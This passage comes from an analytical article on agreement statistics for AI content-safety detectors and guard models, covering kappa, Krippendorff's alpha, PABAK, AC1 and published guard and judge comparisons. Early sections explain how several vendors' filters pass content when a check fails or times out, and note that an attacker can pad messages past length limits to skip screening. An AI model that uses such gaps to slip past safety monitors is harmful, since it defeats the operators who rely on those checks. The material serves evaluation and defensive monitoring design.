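- If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete without filtering. The response still carries the normal success code, and the failure appears only as an error in a separate field. Software that doesn't read this field will treat the message as one that the filter passed.
- If a check in OpenAI's Guardrails can't run, the package by default reports that nothing triggered it. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of the cause. A typing mistake can therefore turn a detector into a null detector, which passes everything. Developers can choose a stricter mode that raises an error instead.
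- Model Armor skips files and text larger than 4 MB, according to Google Cloud. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a company that makes testing tools, adds that Google's Vertex AI platform can skip the screening and continue if Model Armor is unavailable. A normal answer from the model therefore doesn't prove that any screening took place.

Mozilla.ai's *Nemotron Content Safety* documents the opposite policy in a software wrapper for one of NVIDIA's guard models. If the wrapper can't find a readable verdict in the model's output, it marks the message as invalid, which amounts to a flag, and records that the output was unreadable.

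Vendors have started to distinguish skipped checks from clean ones. An earlier version of the Model Armor overview warned that detection became less accurate on text over the length limit and that the service returned no error, so customers could not tell from the verdict that this had happened. Since July 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, most filters report a match if they find malicious content in an over-long text and otherwise report that they skipped detection. Another guard package, described in Mend's *Error handling*, still lets content through by default when a check fails, but it adds a field that marks the failure, which is useful only if the operator logs it.

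Fallback verdicts matter more if the messages that trigger them are harmful more often than average. This is plausible, since an attacker who knows about a length limit can pad a message to exceed it. Suppose that 20,000 of the example pair's million messages are too long for both A and B, and that these include 200 of the 1,000 harmful messages. The long messages are then harmful ten times as often as messages overall. A and B keep their usual error rates on the messages they can read, and the service records a pass for the rest.

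| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both read it and pass | Neither reads it, recorded as a pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmful** | 216 | 504 | 24 | 56 | 200 |
| **Harmless** | 24 | 4,872 | 4,872 | 969,432 | 19,800 |

Joint misses, the harmful messages that both detectors pass, rise from 70 to 256. A now catches 72% of all harmful messages instead of 90%, and B catches 24% instead of 30%. Raw agreement rises from 98.94% to 98.97%, because A and B give the same fallback verdict to every message that neither has processed.

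If the service instead recorded a flag for each of the 20,000 unread messages, raw agreement would still be 98.97%, but positive agreement would rise from 4.5% to 80%. Positive agreement is therefore also misleading when shared failures count as flags, because nearly all the shared flags would come from the length limit. This policy would stop the 200 harmful messages but also raise 19,800 false alarms. If A's fallback were a flag and B's a pass, all 20,000 messages would become disagreements and raw agreement would drop to 96.97%.

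When only one detector fails, it acts as a null detector until it recovers. If B timed out on a random tenth of messages, its raw agreement with A would rise from 98.94% to 98.99%. If B failed completely, agreement would rise to the null detector's 99.41%. An operator monitoring raw agreement for failures would see a slight improvement in both cases.

### Detectors that lean towards passing

Hu's *Safety-Flag* shows how much harm some pass-leaning detectors miss. Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks and translated each benchmark's labels into flag or pass. The benchmarks include prompts that try to trick a model, offensive dialogue, and insults aimed at particular groups. Hu published every model's verdict on each of the roughly 1,400 items.

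Hu also had to translate middle labels. In ToxiGen, one of the seven benchmarks, people had rated statements for toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out the 3s. This avoids an arbitrary decision about the middle, but it probably also makes the test easier, because it removes the statements that people found hardest to classify.

Hu compared four guard models with six general-purpose models. The guard results leave out one benchmark, on everyday moral judgements, because guard models aren't meant to detect that kind of wrongdoing.

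| Detector | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

The two guards that raise the fewest false alarms miss the most harm. ShieldGemma misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories of harm, partly because its policy covers only four types. WildGuard and Aegis look better when false alarms and missed harm are considered together, but their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names, so some of their advantage may come from familiarity with the test material.

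If ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 kept these error rates on traffic in which 0.1% of messages were harmful, they would flag about 3.8% and 4.9% of messages. Even if they never flagged the same message, their raw agreement would be 91.3%. It would probably be higher still on live traffic, since these benchmarks include harmless items chosen to provoke false alarms.

Hu also calculates which model costs an operator least, using the formula

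cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is prevalence and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items, comes out best when prevalence is 5% or less. This ranking needs a null detector beside it. If misses and false alarms cost the same and prevalence is 5%, the formula gives OLMo-2-7B a cost of 0.12 and a detector that passes everything a cost of 0.05. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a miss would have to cost about 76 times as much as a false alarm before ShieldGemma was worth running at all, assuming its benchmark error rates held. For many harms a miss is surely that much worse. But an operator who counts errors equally will keep choosing detectors that flag less, and those detectors will agree with one another more.

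A model's tendency to pass items can depend on how the prompt labels the answers. Hu's prompt offered two answers, A to flag and B to pass. When Hu swapped the letters in a test of four models on three benchmarks, the main type of error reversed in 4 of the 12 combinations, all involving OLMo-2-7B or Gemma-2-9B. On the moral-judgement benchmark, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the harmful items to missing 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%, as if its threshold for flagging had been set much lower. Rewording the instructions had much less effect, and the main type of error stayed the same in 11 of the 12 combinations.

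### The nesting test

Since settings can change verdicts this much, an operator may suspect that two detectors differ only in how strict they are. The operator can test this without labels. If two detectors rank messages identically and differ only in their thresholds, the stricter one flags everything the lenient one flags, plus some others. The lenient detector's flags are *nested* inside the stricter one's, so the cell for messages that only the lenient detector flags must be empty.

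The two detectors with a correlation of 0.5 show how the test works. If the lenient one flags its top 1% of 10,000 messages, it flags 100, while the stricter one might flag its top 10%. If they differed only in strictness, the stricter detector would pass none of those 100 messages. With a correlation of 0.5 it passes about 48, and if the two sets of scores were unrelated it would pass about 90. The example pair fails the test badly, because A flags slightly more messages than B overall but passes 5,000 of the 5,295 that B flags.

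A few exceptions may be noise. The API that Tuzhykov tested changed its decision on 3.2% of messages between identical runs, so an operator should run each detector twice before treating a few exceptions as meaningful. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a detector that flags almost everything will also flag whatever nearly any other detector flags. Detectors that work in sequence also pass the test by design. In its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI says it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal Safety Reasoner model assesses. A smaller classifier must therefore have already selected anything the Safety Reasoner flags, even if the two work in different ways. If the log shows a pass verdict for everything the Safety Reasoner never assessed, those verdicts will also count as agreement.

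Brand-safety services rate web pages so that advertisers can keep their ads away from unsuitable content. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) examines the ratings that three such services, Oracle, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and DoubleVerify, gave to 3,219 articles on 51 news sites. Oracle rated 22% of its articles unsafe and IAS rated 54% unsafe.

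Those percentages come from different sets of articles, but IAS was also stricter where the two could be compared directly. Of the 329 articles that only Oracle and IAS had rated, they disagreed on 98, and IAS gave the unsafe rating in at least 77 of those cases. A lower threshold at IAS would produce this pattern. Across the whole dataset, however, Oracle rated 21 articles unsafe that IAS rated safe. There would be no such articles if the two differed only in strictness, and Smith and colleagues likewise conclude that different tolerance can't explain all the disagreement.

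IAS checks 29 categories and Oracle checks 10. Smith and colleagues compared them on the categories both cover, such as crime and hate speech, and left out articles that neither service had flagged for the category, because the services agree on those by default. In 216 comparisons between Oracle and IAS, both flagged the article 75 times, only Oracle flagged it 75 times, and only IAS flagged it 66 times. So IAS wasn't stricter on the categories they share, and its higher overall rate probably comes largely from the extra ones. Some of the disagreements were mistakes, such as IAS rating an article about a software update for Samsung phones as high risk for drugs.

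These counts depend on how Smith and colleagues turned ratings into verdicts. They treated any risk level from IAS as a flag, including "low", and 39 of the 66 flags that came only from IAS were low. Under a rule like Microsoft's default, which lets low severity through, those 39 disagreements would become agreements, but some of the shared flags would become disagreements.

Missing ratings may also matter. Smith and colleagues excluded 74 articles whose Oracle tag still read "waiting" because it hadn't loaded. Counting them as safe would have lowered Oracle's share of unsafe ratings from 22.2% to 20.8%. They were less strict with IAS, and included an article if IAS had supplied any rating. For 232 articles, the field that holds 22 of the 29 IAS categories had no score. Their rule counts an article as safe when that field lists no unsafe category and the other seven categories are at their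 default value, "veryLow". IAS may therefore have only partly rated some of the 21 articles that break the nesting pattern.

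## What kappa and alpha reveal about rare flags

Two detectors that each flag about 0.5% of messages agree on about 99% of them even if they flag at random. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by comparing the detectors' actual agreement with what their flag rates alone would produce. Both equal 1 when the verdicts match perfectly and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance, but they differ in how chance agreement is calculated.

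### Cohen's kappa, step by step

The calculation starts with raw agreement, which is 98.94% for detectors A and B. The next figure is expected agreement, the level that two independent detectors with the same flag rates would reach, which is 98.89%. This leaves 1.113 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. A and B gain 0.053 of those points, so kappa is 0.053 / 1.113, or 0.047. As a formula:

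κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The 989,105 messages that both detectors pass seem to dominate this formula, but they largely cancel out. Raw agreement is 1 − *f*₁ − *f*₂ + 2*o*, where *o* is the share of messages that both flag. Expected agreement has the same form, with the chance overlap *f*₁*f*₂ in place of *o*. Subtracting one from the other leaves 2(*o* − *f*₁*f*₂). The bottom of the fraction is *f*₁ + *f*₂ − 2*f*₁*f*₂. Dividing both by two gives

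κ = (*o* − *f*₁*f*₂) / (average flag rate − *f*₁*f*₂).

In a million messages, A and B both flag 295, compared with 31 expected by chance. Their individual totals average 5,595. Kappa is therefore (295 − 31) / (5,595 − 31), which is again 0.047.

This second form also shows how kappa relates to positive agreement. Positive agreement is the overlap divided by the average flag rate, and kappa is the same ratio with the chance overlap subtracted from top and bottom. When flags are rare, the chance overlap is tiny and the two measures are nearly equal. For A and B, kappa is 0.047 and positive agreement is 5.3%. Kappa therefore measures the detectors' overlap on harm as poorly as positive agreement does in live traffic, where most flags are false alarms.

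Unlike raw agreement, kappa gives no credit to a null detector, which never flags anything. The null detector's actual overlap with A and the overlap expected by chance are both zero, so kappa is exactly zero. A constant forecast of "no tornado" also gets a kappa of zero, while Finley's own tornado forecasts get 0.36. The threat detector and the drug detector, which never flag the same message, get −0.01.

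"Chance" here means the agreement we would expect if we shuffled each detector's verdicts separately, so that each flagged as many messages as before but in random places. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* describes this as giving each rater its own distribution of labels, which reflects that rater's bias. Kappa holds that bias fixed and measures only whether the flags fall on the same messages.

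Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it still counts agreement caused by a shared error or a shared technical limit. If two detectors react to the same violent words and flag only the same four harmless gaming remarks, their kappa is 1. If a service records a flag for each of the 20,000 messages too long for A and B to read, kappa rises to 0.79, almost entirely because of the length limit.

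### Two classifiers for controversial questions

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) uses kappa to compare two classifiers that a large American technology company was considering as a guardrail to keep unsuitable questions from reaching an "Ask Me Anything" feature built on a language model. Kraus and Kroll took 7,795 questions from PRISM, a dataset of questions written by people, because it includes many that its participants had considered controversial or based on values. One classifier was much stricter than the other.

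| | Strict classifier flags | Strict classifier passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Lenient classifier flags** | 64 | 23 | 87 |
| **Lenient classifier passes** | 988 | 6,720 | 7,708 |
| **Total** | 1,052 | 6,743 | 7,795 |

The classifiers gave the same verdict on 6,784 questions, so raw agreement is 87.0%, but positive agreement is only 11.2% (128 / 1,139). Kraus and Kroll report a kappa of 0.094 and describe it as very low to slight agreement.

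The second form of the formula shows where the 0.094 comes from. If the two classifiers' flags were unrelated, both would flag about 11.7 of the same questions (87 × 1,052 / 7,795). The average of their flag counts is 569.5. Kappa is therefore (64 − 11.7) / (569.5 − 11.7), or 0.094.

The lenient classifier flagged only 87 questions, so the two classifiers could share at most 87 flags. If the strict classifier had flagged all 87, kappa would have been (87 − 11.7) / (569.5 − 11.7), or 0.135, which is the highest value possible with flag rates of 1.1% and 13.5%. The actual kappa of 0.094 is low on a scale that ends at 1, but it is about 69% of the way from chance to that maximum.

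The same ceiling applies to any two detectors with unequal flag rates. If *f*₁ is the lower rate,

highest possible κ = (*f*₁ − *f*₁*f*₂) / (average flag rate − *f*₁*f*₂).

The following figures are for a lenient detector that flags 1% of items, when the stricter one flags all of those and possibly others.

| Flag rate of the stricter detector | Highest possible kappa | Raw agreement at that point |
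|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.66 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 91% |
| 20% | 0.08 | 81% |

A low kappa can mean that two detectors flag different things, or that one flags much more than the other. Kappa is low for A and B because they flag different things. Their flag rates are close enough to allow a kappa as high as 0.95, but their actual kappa is only 0.047.

Unequal strictness explains much, but not all, of the low value for the Cisco researchers' two classifiers. They fail the nesting test because the strict classifier passed 23 of the 87 questions that the lenient one flagged. It would have passed about 75 if the two were unrelated, so their results are closer to nested than to unrelated.

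The effect of the thresholds can also be estimated, if one assumes that the classifiers' underlying scores are jointly normal. The table then implies a correlation of about 0.6 between them. With that correlation, kappa would rise to about 0.36 if the lenient classifier's threshold were low enough to flag 13.5% of questions too. It would be about 0.20 if the strict classifier flagged only 1.1%. Only the thresholds differ between the three cases. (Kappa is lower at 1.1% than at 13.5% even with equal flag rates, and some statisticians therefore object that it is too low when flags are rare.)

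Kraus and Kroll also ran McNemar's test, which compares how many questions each classifier flagged alone. If the classifiers were equally strict, their 1,011 disagreements should divide about evenly, but they divided 988 to 23. The chi-squared value of 919 is far too large to attribute to chance. This confirms the difference in strictness, but the test doesn't use the 64 shared flags, so it can't show whether the classifiers respond to the same questions.

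To choose between the classifiers, Kraus and Kroll surveyed 80 people recruited online about 50 of the 988 questions that only the strict classifier had flagged. Each person saw ten questions and said whether each called for a subjective or value-based answer. Participants leaned towards yes for most of the questions, so Kraus and Kroll chose the strict classifier. The survey is reasonable evidence that many of its extra flags were justified. But the survey included none of the 6,720 questions that both classifiers had passed, so it is not evidence about what the strict classifier missed.

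### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha measures disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Kappa and alpha differ in how they calculate the expected value. Alpha pools the labels from all raters, and its expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ. Alpha is written in terms of disagreement rather than agreement, but this makes no difference in itself because kappa can be written the same way.

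Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a small example in which Meg and Owen each label the same ten items 0 or 1. Meg gives two 1s and Owen gives four. They disagree on four items, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Together they give 20 labels, 14 of them 0 and 6 of them 1. Two of these labels drawn at random without replacement differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095. Kappa for the same labels is 0.091.

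Alpha corrects for small samples by drawing without replacement. In a large sample this hardly matters, so alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also uses a single pooled rate. Artstein and Poesio show that pi is never higher than kappa and equals it only if one rater uses each label as often as the other does. In their example, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, which gives a kappa of 0.348 and a pi of 0.341.

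The gap between kappa and alpha is much larger when flag rates are very unequal. For the controversial questions, alpha is only 0.042, less than half of kappa, and its ceiling is 0.086. Kappa measures how well the two classifiers' flags coincide given that one flags twelve times as often as the other, whereas alpha also counts that difference as disagreement. Alpha is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to use two detectors interchangeably, and kappa to someone who could still adjust the thresholds. For A and B, which flag almost equally often, both measures are 0.047. Between A and the null detector, kappa is zero and alpha is slightly lower, at −0.003, because A flags a little and the null detector never does.

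Alpha also works for any number of raters and allows for missing labels. It excludes items with only one label because there is no second label to compare. A researcher can therefore treat a detector's timeout as a missing label, even if the log recorded it as a pass.

For yes-or-no labels, Krippendorff gives a short formula:

α = 1 − (*n* − 1) × *m* / (*n*₀ × *n*₁).

Here *n* is the total number of labels, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of noes and yeses. With two raters, *m* is the number of items on which they disagree. With more raters, each item adds to *m* the number of pairs of its labels that differ, divided by one less than its number of labels. If five raters say no and one says yes, five pairs differ, so the item adds 5/5 = 1 to *m*.

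### Six judges in six languages

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports both alpha and raw agreement for many sets of verdicts, some of them extremely lopsided. Canada's National Research Council ran the project for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with a co-author from IMDA, Singapore's government agency for digital media.

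The study used two sets of queries adapted from an existing safety benchmark. The first had 300 queries asking for advice or automated decisions in regulated fields, such as whether a named applicant should get a credit card. These were 50 original queries plus five variants of each that changed names, places and currencies. The second set had 56 queries about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered all of them, and Google Translate turned each English query and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

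Six language models then judged every answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini itself, Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They answered yes or no to six questions about each one:

- whether it refused the request outright
- whether it was safe
- whether it was helpful
- whether it explained its decision
- whether it gave enough warnings
- whether it handled cultural details appropriately

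There was no answer key, so the results show consistency and not accuracy.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues first checked whether each judge's verdicts were consistent across languages. Translating an answer shouldn't change whether it is a refusal, so a consistent judge should give all six versions the same verdict. The results for refusal are below, where overlap is the percentage of matching verdicts.

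| Judge | Advice: overlap | Advice: alpha | Violence: overlap | Violence: alpha |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.00% | undefined | 96.12% | 0.91 |
| Command A | 99.89% | 0.00 | 95.97% | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.89% | 0.00 | 98.36% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 | 96.24% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.78% | 0.67 | 99.35% | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.37% | 0.16 | 93.70% | 0.86 |

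On advice, Command A and Gemini have almost the same overlap with their own labels, but alpha is 0.00 for one and 0.86 for the other. The study doesn't report the counts behind these figures, but a single odd label would produce an alpha of exactly 0.00.

Six versions of 300 answers make 1,800 labels. Suppose 1,799 of them are "no" and one is "yes". The answer with the odd label has five mismatched pairs among its 15 pairs of verdicts, so a third of its pairs disagree, and averaged over 300 answers the overlap is 99.89%. In the formula for alpha, *m* is 1, *n*₀ is 1,799 and *n*₁ is 1:

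α = 1 − 1,799 × 1 / (1,799 × 1) = 0.

A lone "yes" always has this effect, however many labels there are, because it has no other "yes" to match. The observed disagreement is therefore as large as it can be with that pool of labels.

Now suppose the judge also recognised one other answer as a refusal in all six languages. There are then seven yeses, and still only one odd label. The overlap is still 99.89%, but alpha becomes

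α = 1 − 1,799 × 1 / (1,793 × 7) = 0.86.

This matches the published figures for Gemini almost exactly, although other patterns could give similar values. If this is the actual pattern, one answer out of 300 accounts for the entire difference between 0.00 and 0.86. Translation may not have caused the odd label. The judges ran at their default temperature, which normally leaves some randomness in a model's output, so a second run in the same language might also have produced it.

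Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that high overlap in such cases reflects how common one label is, not reliability. They are right about the 99.89%, but the 0.00 doesn't prove that Command A can't recognise refusals consistently, because there were almost none to recognise. On the violence queries, where refusals were common, its alpha was 0.91.

A further test on English advice answers supports this reading. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each answer in ten ways, for example more formally or more briefly, and the judges rated the new versions. Command A's overlap on refusal fell slightly, from 99.89% to 99.47%, but its alpha rose from 0.00 to 0.66. Gemma's overlap fell to 99.68% and its alpha rose to 0.82. The study attributes such changes to a more balanced mix of labels, although the overlap and alpha figures together imply that both judges still labelled fewer than 1% of the answers as refusals.

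GPT-4o-mini's alpha on advice is undefined because it gave the same label every time. If all 1,800 labels are "no", observed disagreement is zero, and so is expected disagreement, because any two labels drawn from the pool will match. Alpha divides observed disagreement by expected disagreement, which here means dividing zero by zero. Kappa is also undefined when two detectors both pass everything, for the same reason.

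GPT-4o-mini's labels would be identical whether it correctly identified every answer as a non-refusal or answered "no" regardless of what it read. The violence queries rule out the second explanation for this judge, because it used both labels there and reached an alpha of 0.91. Perfect overlap gives an alpha of 1 when both labels occur, as when Gemma rated the helpfulness of the answers to the violence queries.

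A judge whose safety verdicts match less often across languages can have the higher alpha. Command A's verdicts on advice matched 98.67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.09, while Claude Haiku's matched 80.04% of the time, with an alpha of 0.58. Haiku labeled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it in regulated fields. But it used both labels often, so its verdicts were much less likely to match by chance. Even so, translation changed many of them, and an alpha of 0.58 is still low.

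In one case the study quotes, GPT-4o-mini predicted a named woman's credit score in a single sentence, with no explanation or disclaimer. Gemini judged the English version safe and the Hindi translation unsafe. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

#### Agreement between the judges

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared the six judges with one another in each language. For refusal, the overlap on advice in Telugu was 99.19%, with an alpha of 0.05, while the overlap on violence in English was 95.47%, with an alpha of 0.90. We can calculate the expected disagreement in each case from these rounded figures.

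| Refusal verdicts | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice, Telugu | 0.81% | about 0.85% | 0.05 |
| Violence, English | 4.53% | about 45% | 0.90 |

The judges disagreed more than five times as often about the violence answers as about the advice in Telugu. But the violence answers included many refusals and many non-refusals, so labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have disagreed about 45% of the time. The judges disagreed a tenth as often as that. On the Telugu advice, random labels would have disagreed only 0.85% of the time, and the judges disagreed almost as often.

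Their disagreement about the safety of the advice is more serious, because both measures show it. In English the overlap was 73.77% and alpha was −0.04, and alpha was slightly negative in every other language too. (The French and Farsi results for advice are identical in all twelve figures, probably because of a copying error, so one of those rows is unreliable.) They agreed much more on the safety of the violence answers in English, with an overlap of 91.95% and an alpha of 0.60.

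Much of the disagreement about advice comes from Haiku, whose safety verdicts matched those of the other judges only 44.88% of the time on average. The other five averaged between 79% and 85%. One unusually strict judge can make alpha negative. If one of six judges flags everything and the other five flag nothing, alpha is −0.2. Kappa is zero for each pair that includes the strict judge, because it calculates chance agreement from each judge's own flag rate. The study's average kappas for safety on advice are slightly positive, between 0.02 and 0.10. Neither coefficient shows whether Haiku was too strict or the others too lenient. That depends on whether a model should give such advice at all, and the judges' instructions listed advice in regulated fields as a possible reason to call an answer unsafe.

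The judges also differed when they rated the queries themselves as safe, dual use or unsafe. Gemma rated about 13% of the English advice queries safe, while Llama rated more than 80% safe. Flag rates this far apart would keep the maximum possible kappa low, however closely the judges' reasoning matched.

### Similar flag rates, different flags

Equal flag rates remove the ceiling, but they don't make two detectors flag the same items. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested how five language models respond to harmful questions when given documents to draw on, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Each model received 346 questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents. Three guard models checked each of the 6,920 responses.

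Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of the responses, ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%. The detectors agreed less about which responses to flag than these similar rates might suggest. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and only 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma.

Differences in how often the detectors flag can't explain the lower kappa values. Given their flag rates, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard could reach a kappa of 0.89, and ShieldGemma and WildGuard could reach 0.91. The pair with the highest observed kappa has the lowest possible maximum, 0.80, because its flag rates differ most.

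The published rates and kappas are enough to estimate the overlap. Llama Guard flagged about 980 responses and ShieldGemma about 1,170, but only around 600 were flagged by both. Llama Guard alone flagged about 380, and ShieldGemma alone about 570. Their raw agreement was still about 86%.

The flag rates for particular kinds of harm show where the detectors differ.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
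|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| **All responses** | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma flagged many more answers about chemical weapons than the other detectors did, but almost none about fraud or financial crime. These differences offset each other, so its overall flag rate looks ordinary. It was nearly a null detector on fraud, probably again because its policy is narrow and doesn't name fraud.

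The gap also affected how the benchmark scored the models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser called a response unsafe if at least two of the three guards flagged it. ShieldGemma hardly ever flagged an answer about fraud, so in practice both Llama Guard and WildGuard had to flag it. For an answer about chemical weapons, any two of the three guards could form the majority.

Despite these differences, the three guards showed broadly similar trends across models and conditions. Detectors can therefore support the same conclusion, for instance that models give more harmful answers when a document contains the answer, even though they often flag different answers. This may be good enough for a researcher comparing average rates, but a service that blocks individual messages needs a detector that flags the right ones.

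High agreement meant much more in another comparison from the same study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified why models had refused to answer, and a human annotator checked 100 of its labels, drawn from the different kinds of refusal. They agreed on 85% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.73. The two classifiers for controversial questions agreed slightly more often, on 87.0%, but their kappa was only 0.094.

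## The dispute over low kappa when flags are rare

When two classifiers usually agree but have a kappa as low as 0.094, a researcher can take the low value as a finding about the classifiers or as a sign of a problem with kappa. Statisticians have argued over this since 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti published two articles titled *High agreement but low kappa*. Researchers can now choose among several coefficients that give a much higher figure for the same verdicts.

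### The two paradoxes

Feinstein and Cicchetti's first paradox is that kappa can be very low even when two raters nearly always agree, if one verdict is much more common than the other. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people.

| | Rater B: present | Rater B: absent |
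|---|---:|---:|
| **Rater A: present** | 118 | 5 |
| **Rater A: absent** | 2 | 0 |

The raters agree on 118 people, or 94.4%, but kappa is −0.02, slightly worse than chance. Gwet calculates a Scott's pi of −0.03. Gwet thinks this is counterintuitive and expects these raters to be highly reliable.

"Absent" is the rare verdict here, so it corresponds to a flag. Rater A gave it twice and rater B five times, but never to the same person. Two unrelated raters would share only 0.08 such verdicts on average, so the lack of overlap isn't strong evidence against these raters. But it also gives no reason to trust either of them when they say "absent".

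The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters flag at different rates than when they flag at the same rate. Suppose two detectors flag the same 40 of 100 messages, both pass another 20 and disagree on the remaining 40. If each detector alone flags 20 of those 40, kappa is 0.17. If the first detector flags all 40 and the second none, kappa is 0.29. The flag rates are then 80% and 40%, which lowers chance agreement from 52% to 44%, so the same raw agreement of 60% exceeds it by more.

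The second paradox hardly matters when flags are rare, so the dispute is about the first. If two detectors flag the same 5 of 1,000 messages and disagree on 20 others, kappa is 0.32 when the disagreements divide evenly and 0.33 when they all go one way.

### PABAK

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. The formula is

PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1.

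This is kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%, as if each detector's alternative to judging a message were to toss a coin. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, also give the two indices that Byrt and colleagues wanted researchers to report along with kappa. The prevalence index is PI = (*a* − *d*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of items, and it is far from zero when one verdict dominates. The bias index is BI = (*b* − *c*) / *N*, and it is far from zero when one detector flags much more than the other. Kappa can be written in terms of all three:

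κ = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

This formula shows both paradoxes. For a given raw agreement, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa, and a larger bias index raises it.

For detectors A and B, the prevalence index is −0.989 and the bias index is 0.0006. PABAK is 0.979, which is the kappa they would have if both indices were zero. The adjustment replaces their real table, in which they share 295 flags, with one in which they share 494,700 flags, both pass 494,700 messages, and each alone flags 5,300. Detectors with that second table would flag half of all traffic and nearly always flag the same messages.

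PABAK is simply raw agreement on another scale, so it always ranks pairs of detectors in the same order as raw agreement does.

### AC1

Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is based on the assumption that raters give the answer when they know it and guess when they don't. Under this assumption, agreement is due to chance only when at least one of the two raters has guessed. Gwet also assumes that a guess is equally likely to be either verdict, so the raters agree on half of the items where at least one of them guesses.

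Nobody can see which verdicts were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts divide. If *p* is the average of the two flag rates, the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*). This equals 1 when the raters flag half of the items, and it approaches 0 when they give nearly every item the same verdict. Multiplying by one half gives

chance agreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

AC1 = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

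*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that the chance terms in AC1 and Scott's pi always add up to 1 for yes-or-no verdicts. A and B have an average flag rate of 0.56%, so the agreement expected by chance is 98.9% under pi and 1.1% under AC1. Pi's figure is the agreement two detectors would reach by flagging at random at that rate. AC1's figure is low because its calculation treats the scarcity of flags as evidence that the detectors rarely guess.

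That inference is doubtful for safety detectors. Gwet's model assumes that a rater's verdict is correct unless it is a coin-toss guess. A rater who guesses on a share θ of items is then right on a share 1 − θ/2 of harmful and harmless items alike. Sensitivity therefore can't fall below 50%, and it must equal the share of harmless items that the rater passes. B catches 30% of harmful messages and passes 99.5% of harmless ones, which no value of θ can produce. B's misses are consistent errors in one direction rather than guesses, and the model doesn't allow for such errors.

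### Separate figures for flags and passes

In their second article, Feinstein and Cicchetti recommended reporting positive and negative agreement separately rather than proposing a new coefficient. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare this to reporting sensitivity and specificity for a diagnostic test. For A and B, positive agreement is 5.3% and negative agreement is 99.47%, which shows that the detectors agree about what to pass but not about what to flag.

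This remedy makes no assumption about guessing, but it gives no single number for ranking detectors, which may be why fewer people use it. Neither figure is corrected for chance, but when flags are rare, the correction would change positive agreement very little. Two detectors that flagged at random, at the same rates as A and B, would have a positive agreement of 0.6%.

### Rater skill and the reliability of labels

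Gwet's best argument against kappa is that it can fall even when the raters' skill doesn't change. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of harmful items and 95% of harmless items correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 90.5% of items at any prevalence. Gwet shows that kappa still falls towards zero as harmful items become rare, however good such raters are.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Positive agreement |
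|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
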